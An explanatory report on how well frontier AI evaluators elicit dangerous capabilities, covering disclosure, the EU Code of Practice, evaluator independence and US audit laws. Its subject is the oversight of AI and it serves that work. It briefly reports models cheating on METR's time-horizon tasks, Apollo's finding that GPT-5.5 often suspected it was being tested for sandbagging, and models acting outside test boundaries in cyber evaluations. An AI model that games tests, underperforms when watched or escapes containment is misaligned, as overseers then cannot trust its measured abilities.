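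METR says it may have overestimated how much elicitation adds because it chose tasks that suited the best agents built on GPT-4. But it also thinks other people could probably improve the agents much more, especially if they could fine-tune the models freely.

### Comparing forecasts with later results

After a release, outsiders can see whether the testers were right. METR recommends asking a second team to try to beat the first team's score, and later comparing the evaluators' forecast with how well AI agents perform. That later comparison comes closest to what the public needs to know, because it uses the efforts of the people whose results the testers were trying to predict.

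Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 15 of 40 hacking tasks and predicts that nobody will get it to solve more than 20 within six months. If an outside team gets it to solve 32 in the second month, the developer learns that its testers were weak or its margin was too small, and it can use a wider margin for the next model. Without a published prediction, the developer could say that it had always expected some improvement.

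Comparing a team's prediction with the scores others later reach comes too late to protect anyone from the model that was tested. New tools may also have raised the later scores, which would then be weak evidence about the original testers' skill. If nobody reports beating the prediction, perhaps nobody tried, or those who succeeded kept quiet. Several predictions that held up under serious attempts to beat them would be good evidence that a team is competent.

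### What developers disclose

Outsiders can apply these checks only if developers publish enough about their tests. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers, argues that a claim about a model's abilities applies only to one testing setup if it leaves out how the testers elicited those abilities.

The most detailed guide for developers is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting on tests of chemical and biological abilities. It was developed with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Under the standard, developers should describe their elicitation techniques in sufficient detail and state the exact version of the model and which safeguards were active. They should also report how many times the testers ran each test, what result would have proved the conclusion wrong, whether anyone notably disagreed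 about the results, and how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before release. If some of this is too dangerous to publish, the developer can give it to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then adds a statement to the report.

STREAM's checklist has items on who the human graders were and how the developer recruited the people whose scores it compares with the model's, but none on who did the elicitation, how many people took part or how many hours they worked. A developer could satisfy every item after two engineers had spent an afternoon on the prompts. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the tests.

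Canada's industry department has published similar advice for an international network of government testing bodies. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state at least the purpose, method, model settings and limitations of a test, along with any conflicts of interest. Disclosing those conflicts would help readers judge the testers' incentives, but the list does not include staff numbers or working time either.

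In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had disclosed about elicitation for one model each:

| Company and model | Repeated attempts and budgets | Other techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits in hacking tests, five attempts in a virology test | Revised prompts after studying failures, used tools and a version of the model trained not to refuse |
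| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Twelve attempts at each hacking challenge | Used tools in hacking tests, and special training, scaffolds and prompts "where relevant", without saying which tests used which |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in hacking tests, 50 in tests for deceptive behaviour | Used scaffolds, tools and prompt engineering |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

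These models are now old, and the companies may have disclosed more about later ones. The entries for the first three companies would help another team repeat some of the tests, but they would not show whether a company's testers ran out of ideas or time, because the comparison covers techniques and not the people who used them.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued more broadly in 2025 that the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly failed to support the companies' claims. His reason was that the reports rarely explained why their results, which often looked strong, showed that the models were safe. He also thought the companies were under-eliciting their models and publishing too little for outsiders to tell by how much.

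Companies' safety frameworks, which set out their testing policies in advance, can be just as vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75% for explaining how its elicitation would match attackers' efforts. The developer had promised to consider attackers' resources and had listed techniques such as fine-tuning and multi-agent setups, but it lost marks because it didn't say what resources it expected attackers to have or how much computing power it would use for fine-tuning.

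Some system cards, such as Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.6, now report how long outside testers had. Readers need the same figures for in-house teams, which do most of the testing. A useful entry might read: "Two elicitation engineers and a vulnerability researcher worked on this test for nine days after setup. They changed the scaffold six times. The last two changes each raised the score by less than one task, and the team had three untested ideas when it stopped."

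Hours alone would be a poor measure, since one entrant in Palisade's hacking contest matched a team that had worked far longer. A company could also make a weak effort look better by including meetings in the total. The results of the team's last few changes and the ideas it never tried would be better evidence, and an outside reviewer could check both against the transcripts.

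## What minimum time, staffing and independence do the standards ask for?

Outsiders rarely learn how much effort went into a test, but they could trust the result more if they knew the minimum effort the rules require. The most detailed rules of this kind are in the EU Code of Practice, in the safety and security chapter's appendix on testing the most advanced models.

Independent experts wrote the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. According to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the Code. In September 2026 the page listed 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba weren't on the list. The page still offered the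 July 2025 text.

### How hard the testers must try

Signatories must meet the appendix's conditions when they carry out a full risk assessment, which is required at least before they put a model on the EU market. During development they can run lighter tests, at points they choose, without meeting the conditions. The conditions therefore apply mainly at release, which Apollo Research considers too late for some dangers. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

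For each risk, testers must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, to minimise the chance that they fail to draw out the model's full capabilities or that it deceives them. The Code's examples include giving the model more computing power per attempt, adding scaffolding and tools, fine-tuning it and improving the prompts. Testers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who would misuse the model. Their elicitation must also match the way ordinary customers will use it. If OpenAI planned to release a coding model inside Codex, for example, it could not test that model only through a bare chat window.

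In April 2025 OpenAI defended its limited use of fine-tuning in misuse tests by saying that no standard required it. Three months later the Code came close to requiring it. The Code lists fine-tuning as only one of several examples, so a company could argue that other methods are enough, but that argument is weak for a model with published weights. Attackers can fine-tune their own copies of such a model, and testers have to match what attackers can do.

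A developer partly decides how much effort it must match, because it writes the misuse scenarios itself. If its only scenario were a lone beginner trying to make a virus with a chatbot's help, its testers could use only the prompts a beginner would write. But the Code's description of biological risk covers a larger possible impact as well as lower barriers to entry, so the developer would also have to consider a trained group trying to do something worse.

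The Code's security rules, which cover model theft, describe an attacker roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The Code gives no such figures for the misuser whom testers have to match. If "several months" means three, the ten professionals have about 600 person-days, while two engineers who test a model for a week have ten. A company that took the same group as the misuser in its hacking tests would have to explain how its testers could match them.

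### Who may do the testing

Every testing team must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the field where the harm would occur. The Code gives three indicative qualifications, any of which can show either kind of expertise:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk
- having designed an evaluation method for the risk that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used
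- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

The rule applies to the team as a whole, so a company can combine virologists and machine-learning specialists, as SecureBio does.

None of the three qualifications measures skill at elicitation. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 team would probably meet the second one, since it published an evaluation method that others have used, but Glazunov and Brand got far better results from the same model. A better qualification might be a record of finding hidden abilities in prepared models, as in AISI's blind exercise, but too few teams have taken part in such exercises for a standard to rely on them.

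The Code also requires that teams have enough resources, including access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, relevant training data, past test results, and enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and reruns. The company must provide "adequate" staff, but the Code sets no minimum number. If the company hires outside evaluators, it may rely on their assurance that they have enough people. Teams must also have the budget and engineering support to inspect their results and fix software bugs or refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

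### What the 20 business days mean

Under the Code, testers must have time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their tests. How much time depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This is not a fixed rule, although Charnock and colleagues at one point describe it as a requirement.

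A company can therefore give testers less time and still follow the Code, but it should be able to explain why its risk or method is unlike most. Rerunning a familiar set of hacking tasks on a slightly updated model might justify less time. Apollo thought it needed new experiments for Claude Opus 4.6, which would be a reason to allow more than 20 days.

The Code's definition of "appropriate" is also open to dispute. A measure is appropriate if it is suitable and necessary for its purpose, whether it follows best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means what the developers of the most advanced models accept as working best, so if they all came to accept one-week tests as the best way to assess a risk, a company could call a week best practice. The Code's introduction weakens that argument. It says that signatories recognise they will often need at least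 the state of the art, and that the Code should be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce serious risks.

It is also unclear whether testers must be able to use the model for all 20 days. The period covers designing and debugging the tests, and a team can do much of that before the model arrives. If an evaluator spent 15 business days preparing and then had the model for five, the company could argue that it had given the full 20 days. The evaluator could object that it had only five days to test the model itself, which it can't do in advance. Access has often lasted a week or less, so the difference between the two readings is large.

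The appendix gives no reasoning for the figure of 20 business days. METR, which does this work, guesses that a small, experienced team would need about a month for METR's own procedure, which mildly supports the figure. No named outside evaluator is known to have worked on a model for 20 business days before its release, though METR may have had access to GPT-5 for that long.

The same condition covers in-house teams, but readers can't compare them with the figure because companies hardly ever publish how long those teams had.

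### When a company can do without outsiders

By default, signatories to the Code must have both their own staff and qualified, independent outside evaluators test the model. The outside evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and proper information security, and must agree to protect any confidential material they see. The Frontier Model Forum recommends outside assessments "where appropriate" and leaves the decision to the company.

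The company must also give outside testers adequate time, access and information, and may not store or analyse their prompts or the model's replies without their express permission. Otherwise it could learn which questions they ask and train its next model on those questions.

There are two exceptions. A company may skip outside testing of a risk if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an older model that already counts as safe. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor increases, and the company must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

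Benchmarks can miss differences between two models. A company that looked only at OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores could have concluded that GPT-5 was no more dangerous than o3, although XBOW got far better hacking results with GPT-5. OpenAI didn't use the exception, since it arranged outside hacking tests of GPT-5. The Code also tells companies to leave a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement errors but doesn't specify how wide.

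The other exception is for companies that can't find anyone suitable. They must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators they identified. They must then take the extra uncertainty into account when they decide whether the risk is acceptable, but they can choose how much weight to give it.

A company could exploit this exception by publishing a call for evaluators that offers no fee and no right to publish, receiving no good applications, and truthfully reporting that it had found nobody. Appendix 3 has no rule on pay or publication. A regulator could object that such a search wasn't a serious effort, especially if the company had offered better terms for its last model and received applications.

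### Who counts as independent?

Under the Code, an independent external evaluator has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, its subsidiaries or its associates. The developer must have no control over the evaluator's conclusions or recommendations, and contracts and conflict-of-interest policies should prevent such control. The definition clearly excludes the developer's employees, but evaluators with other ties to the developer are harder to classify.

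The definition excludes evaluators who depend on the developer's money, but an evaluator can take that money without depending on it. A security firm that earns 2% of its income from OpenAI can afford to lose the contract, but a two-person consultancy that earns 80% from OpenAI can't, even if its fee doesn't depend on what it finds. The Code gives no percentage, so it's unclear whether a firm at 30% would qualify. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome, which would help its case, but that wouldn't be enough to show independence if one developer provided most of its income.

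A separate problem is that some contracts, such as OpenAI's, require testers to get approval before they publish. The Code's definition covers an evaluator's freedom to reach conclusions and make recommendations, but doesn't mention the freedom to publish them. SecureBio, which needs Anthropic's consent to publish its reviews, could therefore count as independent on this point even if its findings were never published. A developer that can demand changes to the wording of a conclusion comes closer to controlling it than one that can only block publication.

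The Code requires developers to give outside evaluators adequate computing budgets, so free credits for testing the developer's own model can't disqualify a non-profit as financially dependent. Otherwise, no evaluator could meet both the budget and independence requirements. Credits for the evaluator's other research are more like a donation, so the test is whether it could carry on if the developer withdrew them. METR probably could, since it has large donations and works with several developers, but a small group that runs all its research on one company's credits might not.

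Government institutes pass the financial and management tests most easily, since taxpayers fund them and ministers or civil servants run them. They are weakest on the operational test, because they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, as every other evaluator does. If needing permission counted as operational dependence, no evaluator could be independent, so the Code must mean something narrower, such as relying on the developer for staff or for the evaluator's other work.

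The EU definition does not cover an evaluator's dependence on developers for access to their models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. An evaluator could therefore meet every part of the definition and still soften its report to keep its access.

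Independence is hardest to judge for embedded evaluators. METR's researchers at Anthropic work on the company's computers and use its internal tools, which looks like operational dependence in the ordinary sense of the words. But Anthropic doesn't pay METR and can't veto what it publishes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much control by the developer over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the evaluator's independence or credibility. It suggests rotating evaluators and agreeing access rights in advance, so that the developer can't easily restrict them during a review.

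The security measures it lists for embedded evaluators include company-managed devices and activity logging. These make sense when an outsider can see secret material, but a company that logs everything on an evaluator's computer may also store the inputs and outputs of the evaluator's tests. Under the Code, the company would need the evaluator's express permission to do that, but an evaluator who wants access may feel unable to refuse.

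Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, shows why a test of independence should cover more than financial dependence. It is large enough to easily survive losing Anthropic's business, but it gains when Anthropic does well because the two companies have a joint business group. The evaluators' open letter would rule out such a tie. Under the EU definition, whether Accenture counts as independent depends on whether its conflict-of-interest policies are "suitable".

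### The evaluators' own standard, and three levels of access

Evaluators have also written their own standard, AEF-1, which covers the minimum operating conditions for independent outside evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum published the first version, by Conrad Stosz and colleagues, on 4 December 2025. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the forum's founding members include METR, SecureBio, Transluce and the research organisation RAND, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

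AEF-1, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", so the access an evaluator needs depends on the question. An evaluator who wants to know whether a known jailbreak still works may only need to send prompts. One who suspects that the model is hiding an ability may need to train it, as the investigators in AISI's blind exercise did. An evaluator can also cite a shared standard when turning down poor terms, so that the refusal doesn't sound like a personal complaint.

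Charnock and colleagues object that neither AEF-1 nor the Code describes concretely when each kind of access is necessary. They propose three levels, which they believe correspond to the three ways of being "appropriate" in the Code:

| Level | Access to the model | Information for the evaluator | Matching term in the Code | Where it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Sends prompts and reads replies, sometimes with raw reasoning or safeguards off | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a yes-or-no statement about internal results | Best practice | A minor update or a low-risk model |
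| AL2 | Can also fine-tune the model on chosen data and see some of its internal signals | Substantial, such as how the company ran its own tests | State of the art | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Full access to internal signals, with freedom to change how the model is trained | Comprehensive, such as full internal reports and transcripts | More innovative | A step-change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

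These definitions don't specify a number of days. Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate scale, which runs from no access before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days. An evaluator could in principle have prompts alone for two months, or the deepest access for only three days, which would waste much of that access.

METR's test of GPT-5 looks closest to AL1. METR could read the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI gave it assurances about internal results. Charnock and colleagues place both at their lowest levels. GPT-5 was a major release, and the Code's signatories accept that they will often need at least the state of the art, so Charnock and colleagues' scheme points to AL2 for such a model. If they have matched the levels to the Code correctly, one of the best-documented outside tests of 2025 fell one level short. The match is their own reading, and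 they expect the standards to change over time.

### What OpenAI and the government institutes recommend

OpenAI published its playbook for outside evaluators in May 2026, ten months after the Code. It advises evaluators to state which claim they are testing: that a model can do something, that its safeguards hold, or that one model is better than another. To test what a model can do, OpenAI recommends the strongest credible setup that a capable user would reasonably use. To compare models, it recommends the same tasks, scoring and budget for each. Evaluators who confuse these two kinds of test may use a plain scaffold that is fair for comparing models, then treat the score as the most a model can do.

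The playbook and the Code agree on much of the technique. Both call for effort that matches the attacker's. OpenAI adds a warning that testers who use an unrealistically large budget may exaggerate how likely or severe an attack is. They differ on what the company has to provide:

| | EU Code, Appendix 3 | OpenAI's playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Time for testers | Enough to design, run and analyse the tests, with at least 20 business days as an example | No minimum |
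| Staff | Technical and domain expertise on each team, with indicative qualifications | No qualifications |
| Computing budget | Enough for long runs, parallel runs and reruns | Report it, and call the score a lower bound if it is still rising |
| Elicitation | At least state of the art, matching misusers and expected use | The strongest credible setup, with Codex as a baseline |
| Independence | No dependence on the developer, and freedom from its control over conclusions | No test of independence |
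| Enforcement | Voluntary to sign, with reports to the European AI Office | None, since it is advice |

Some of OpenAI's examples show why the missing rows matter. When METR tested GPT-5.4, it first estimated the model's time horizon at about 13 hours. People then read the successful runs, found that the model had cheated in some of them, and cut the estimate to about 6 hours. When Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose, the model answered correctly. Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found clear signs in 52% of the samples that the model suspected its alignment was being tested.

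OpenAI recommends such checks for every assessment, but they require staff and days of work, and the playbook doesn't guarantee evaluators either one. It lists "wall-clock time" among the details that future standards should require in reports, but that is how long the model ran, so an evaluator could report it without revealing that the whole test took one afternoon.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a network of public bodies that test AI. Its ten members include Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives outside evaluators guidance on automated tests. It doesn't cover expert red teaming or uplift studies, which need the most specialist staff and time, so an evaluator who followed it in full would still complete only the first part of a dangerous-capability assessment.

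UK AISI reports that the network's members also discussed which work evaluators should put first, including in elicitation, when money, people and time are limited. The French institute's answer, as UK AISI summarises it, is to start by working out which decision the test should inform. This is sensible advice for an evaluator that has three days, but unlike the Code's 20 days, it gives an evaluator no grounds for asking a developer for more time.

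### Objections to minimum standards

A list of credentials may keep out people who are good at the work. Some of the best hackers have no PhD and have never published a paper. The Code partly addresses this by calling its qualifications indicative and accepting equivalent experience. But that flexibility may make it too loose, since a company could find someone with three years in a relevant job for almost any team. Asking teams to publish their results on models with known hidden abilities would exclude fewer good people and show more about how skilled the teams are.

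Delay is a more serious objection. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 73 days after Claude Opus 4.5. Twenty business days are four weeks, more than a third of that gap. A company that finished a model, handed it to evaluators and waited would lose weeks to its rivals each time. Starting the tests on earlier checkpoints would shorten the wait, and the Code lets signatories reuse parts of earlier assessments that still apply. The delay would be shorter for modest updates than for models with new abilities, which evaluators most need time to test.

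Some evidence supports companies' concerns about security. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents during cyber evaluations in which a model acted outside the test's intended boundaries. The testers' configurations and controls, together with the models' growing abilities, had allowed this. Such tests often run with lowered safeguards, so a mistake can be worse than it would be with the public version. Giving evaluators access can also leak secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and note that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

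They reply that other industries protect secrets from inspectors every day, with temporary accounts, background checks, supervised reading rooms and limits on what each person can see. Evaluators can study a model's internal signals through an interface while its weights stay on the developer's servers. Some newer tools would hide even more but aren't ready for wide use. Secure enclaves, for example, still need all parties to be online at the same time. Keeping the work in-house wouldn't remove the danger of escapes, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The incidents are a good reason to require strong containment from whoever runs the test.

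There may also be too few qualified evaluators. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten companies each release three models a year that need a full assessment, and that a separate outside team tests each model for each of the Code's four named risks. That makes 120 tests a year. If each test takes 20 days and a team works 220 days a year, a team can do eleven tests, so the work would occupy about eleven teams all year. Teams also need to spend half their time building new tasks, which raises the number to 22. Biological and other weapons risks alone would require five or six of these teams, in a field where one small non-profit already works with every leading developer.

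The illustration uses ten companies because the drafters of the safety chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 developers would be subject to its obligations, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They also doubted that the AI Act's threshold, which is based on the computing power used in training, would remain a good way to identify the most advanced models. If many more companies came under the rules, the shortage would be worse, and the burden would fall on firms with less money. Smaller signatories can ask the European AI Office for help. METR (2025) has published a free template for the safety framework that signatories must write, with sections on qualified teams and adequate resources. The template saves some paperwork but doesn't provide specialists such as virologists.

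The Code's exception for failed searches lets releases go ahead without outside testing. That is practical while evaluators are scarce, but it also reduces demand for outside testing, and that demand would pay for more evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie describe the present funding, partly philanthropic, as unpredictable and insufficient. A virologist is unlikely to leave a secure job for an evaluation group that may have no contract next year. Developers could make the funding more predictable by committing several years ahead to buy a set amount of outside testing, whether or not they have a model ready for release.

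## Which laws and audit schemes check the evaluators?

Companies choose whether to sign the EU Code, and nobody has to follow OpenAI's playbook. Several laws, though, now apply to developers whether or not they agree. Most require a developer to publish a testing policy, follow it and describe the results honestly. None fixes a minimum number of days for testing, and only the EU's sets a standard of effort beyond what the developer itself has promised:

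| Law | Takes effect | Outside check | Quality of elicitation | Evaluator's qualifications | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | The Commission may test a model or appoint experts to do it | Developers' tests must reflect the state of the art | Appointed experts need AI expertise and independence from AI providers | No minimum in the Act, 20 business days as an example in the Code |
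| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Compulsory yearly audit of large developers | Only what the developer's own framework promises | Demonstrated competence, no financial interest | No minimum |
| California, SB 813 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Voluntary | Applicants describe their methods to the state | Criteria on expertise, conflicts and independence | No minimum |
| California, AB 1405 | Registration from 1 January 2029 | Voluntary, but auditors must register | Not covered | A competent team, with limits on ties to the company | No minimum |
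| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | None required | Only what the developer's own framework promises | Not covered | No minimum |

### The EU's power to run its own tests

Under the AI Act, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and document how they tried to provoke dangerous behaviour. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and, if these aren't enough, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the developer's ordinary interface or deeper access, including to the source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the tests raise serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict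 or withdraw the model.

AISI and its American counterpart can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The Commission doesn't need the developer's agreement, but its powers cover models that a company puts on the EU market, so it will probably run most of its own tests after release. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. That gives OpenAI extra time for o3 but not for GPT-5, which it released five days after the cutoff.

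If a company that has signed the Code gives outside evaluators only four days with a model that has new abilities, the Commission would have to argue that the testing fell short of the state of the art in order to fine it. The Code would be good evidence for that, but missing its 20 business days isn't enough on its own, because that figure is an example in a voluntary code. A company that hasn't signed has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

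The Act's criteria for the Commission's experts include knowledge of AI but not of virology or hacking, so the Commission would have to look for expertise in those fields on its own initiative. The Act sets a deadline for the developer to provide access but doesn't guarantee how long the experts can keep it.

### A yearly audit in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A late draft of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it uses outsiders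 to assess risk. Each must also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied.

The draft's rules on the auditor's finances are fairly thorough. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may pay a fee but can't make it depend on the result. The rules on skill are less demanding. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of advanced models. A large accounting firm could qualify by hiring a few specialists, even if none of them had ever got a model to write an exploit. The audit report must list everyone who worked on the audit, so readers could at least look them up.

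Under the Illinois law, auditors check the quality of elicitation only against the developer's own promises. OpenAI, for example, promised to run misuse tests on fine-tuned models, and the Financial Times found that it had only partly kept that promise. If the promise had been in an Illinois framework, the auditor would have had to report the gap as a deviation and explain it. But if the company had promised only "appropriate testing", it might have passed after very little effort. Developers therefore have a reason to promise little, though a vague framework is at least public and open to criticism.

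Another clause applies more directly to claims that a model can't do something. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If a company announced that its model can't help anyone make a virus, even though its testers had reported that scores were still rising when they stopped, a court would have to consider whether the announcement was reasonable, and therefore how hard the testers tried.

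Only the state's attorney general can bring such a case, and the penalty is at most $3 million per violation, according to Capitol News Illinois. That is 0.6% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company the law covers, so bad publicity may matter more.

Staff who see a test cut short may also be able to report it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's account, describes an anonymous reporting channel that large developers must maintain. The company must update an employee who files a report every month and send its directors a summary every quarter.

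The audits will come too late to affect most launches. If a developer kept releasing models as quickly as Anthropic followed Claude Opus 4.5 with 4.6, it would release five between audits. The developer can also redact the published report to protect trade secrets or public safety, and under the draft, state officials receive the redacted version too. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, but the draft doesn't give the auditor the right to dispute the redactions publicly, as METR can with Anthropic's redactions.

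### California and New York

California's legislature nearly required audits before Illinois did. An early version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on advanced models, would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year, but lawmakers dropped the clause. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, lists other failed proposals. The committee thought the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit, what standards they must use and how independent they must be.

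In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on outside audits, CIO Dive reported. The first, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering.

Registered auditors must assemble a team with the knowledge the audit needs, including any specialised expertise. They may not audit their own work, and their staff may not negotiate for a job with the company being audited during the audit. Anyone who had material responsibility for the audited subject at the company in the past 12 months may not join the team.

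The auditor's report must also disclose anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in access. If a developer withheld the transcripts of failed runs, for example, the auditor would have to disclose that. These disclosures would help anyone judging a clean test result, but AB 1405 only requires the auditor to give the report to the company and doesn't require publication.

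The register probably won't cover most dangerous-capability testing. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Testing whether a model can write an exploit isn't that kind of assessment, so METR and SecureBio could probably keep testing models without registering. An outsider who checked whether a company had followed the framework it published under SB 53 would probably have to register. Reviews like METR's of Anthropic's risk reports might or might not count as covered audits.

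The second law, whose text is in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), comes closer to checking how evaluators work. By 1 January 2028 a state agency must develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. Applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess, a requirement worded much like the EU Code's. It must also set up procedures for suspending an organisation, for instance over conflicts of interest or conduct that casts doubt on its competence.

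Hiring one of these organisations is voluntary. In an early version of the bill, certification would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. Under the enacted law, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence in court but doesn't decide the case. Developers therefore have less reason to look for a lenient certifier, or to hire any certifier.

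New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will let the state hold developers to their published frameworks. Like California, New York doesn't require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and the Act has no whistleblower provisions. The state will therefore have to find out about weak tests without help from an auditor or a protected employee.

All three states exclude risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A developer could therefore argue that its model's advice on growing a virus contains nothing beyond what is in a textbook. Only a virologist could judge that claim, but the Illinois draft's competence rule mentions only expertise in the safety of AI models.

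### Promises and drafts in Washington

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Judging by that description, a company could comply by hiring an auditor who reviews procedures and never tests a model. It is also hard to tell what the accord has changed. Anthropic brought in METR in October and OpenAI named its four assessors in November, but both had promised embedded evaluators before signing.

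In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of a federal law, the Great American AI Act, which the California committee's analysis summarises. A federal centre would license verification organisations, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and revoke the licences of those that broke the rules. Large developers would have to hire one of these organisations twice a year. It would check both whether the developer had complied and whether its framework was adequate, so unlike an auditor in Illinois, it could object that a company's testing policy was too weak.

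Dario Amodei argued in the same month that a qualified outsider should be required to test the models themselves. The requirement would cover every model above a computing threshold and four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government would then be able to block or reverse a release. His scheme comes closest of these to making an inability claim pass an outside test before launch, but it would still need rules on how long and how hard the outsider had to try.

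### What an assurance level would tell a reader

Two audits of the same company can deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to show how much confidence an audit gives. They range from an audit of one system over a limited time to continuous verification that a dishonest company couldn't fool. The last column of this table applies them to an invented claim that a model can't write a working exploit:

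| Level | What the auditor relies on | Is it feasible? | What a reader could conclude about the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, mostly about one system | Yes, the peak of practice in January 2026 | An outsider looked for faults in the claim, using what the company handed over |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements, across the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading companies | The auditor compared the claim with internal records, such as earlier checkpoints' scores |
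| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions, with more of the company's systems and processes in view | Not yet | The auditor also checked whether those records were complete |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out material deception by the company | Not yet | The company isn't hiding a successful exploit |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a general baseline for developers of advanced models. METR's access as an embedded evaluator at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than the outside tests of 2025 did, though that depends on how one reads the definitions.

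Even an AAL-4 audit couldn't establish that the model lacks the ability. Suppose an honest company's scaffold cuts off the model's view of each error message, so every exploit fails. An auditor with complete access could confirm that the company ran the tests it described and reported them truthfully, but the claim that the model lacks the ability would still be false. The levels measure how far a reader can trust the company's account, not how well the company elicited the model's abilities. Brundage and colleagues partly address this by saying auditors should be able to choose their own metrics and criteria instead of just validating the company's.

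They also want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions change. For example, an auditor could write that a finding about hacking holds until someone publishes a scaffold that raises scores on a named benchmark by more than a tenth. A clean result could then lapse even if the developer had not changed the model.

The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get more work if companies followed the paper's advice. Contributors don't necessarily endorse every claim in it.

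### Should evaluators need a licence?

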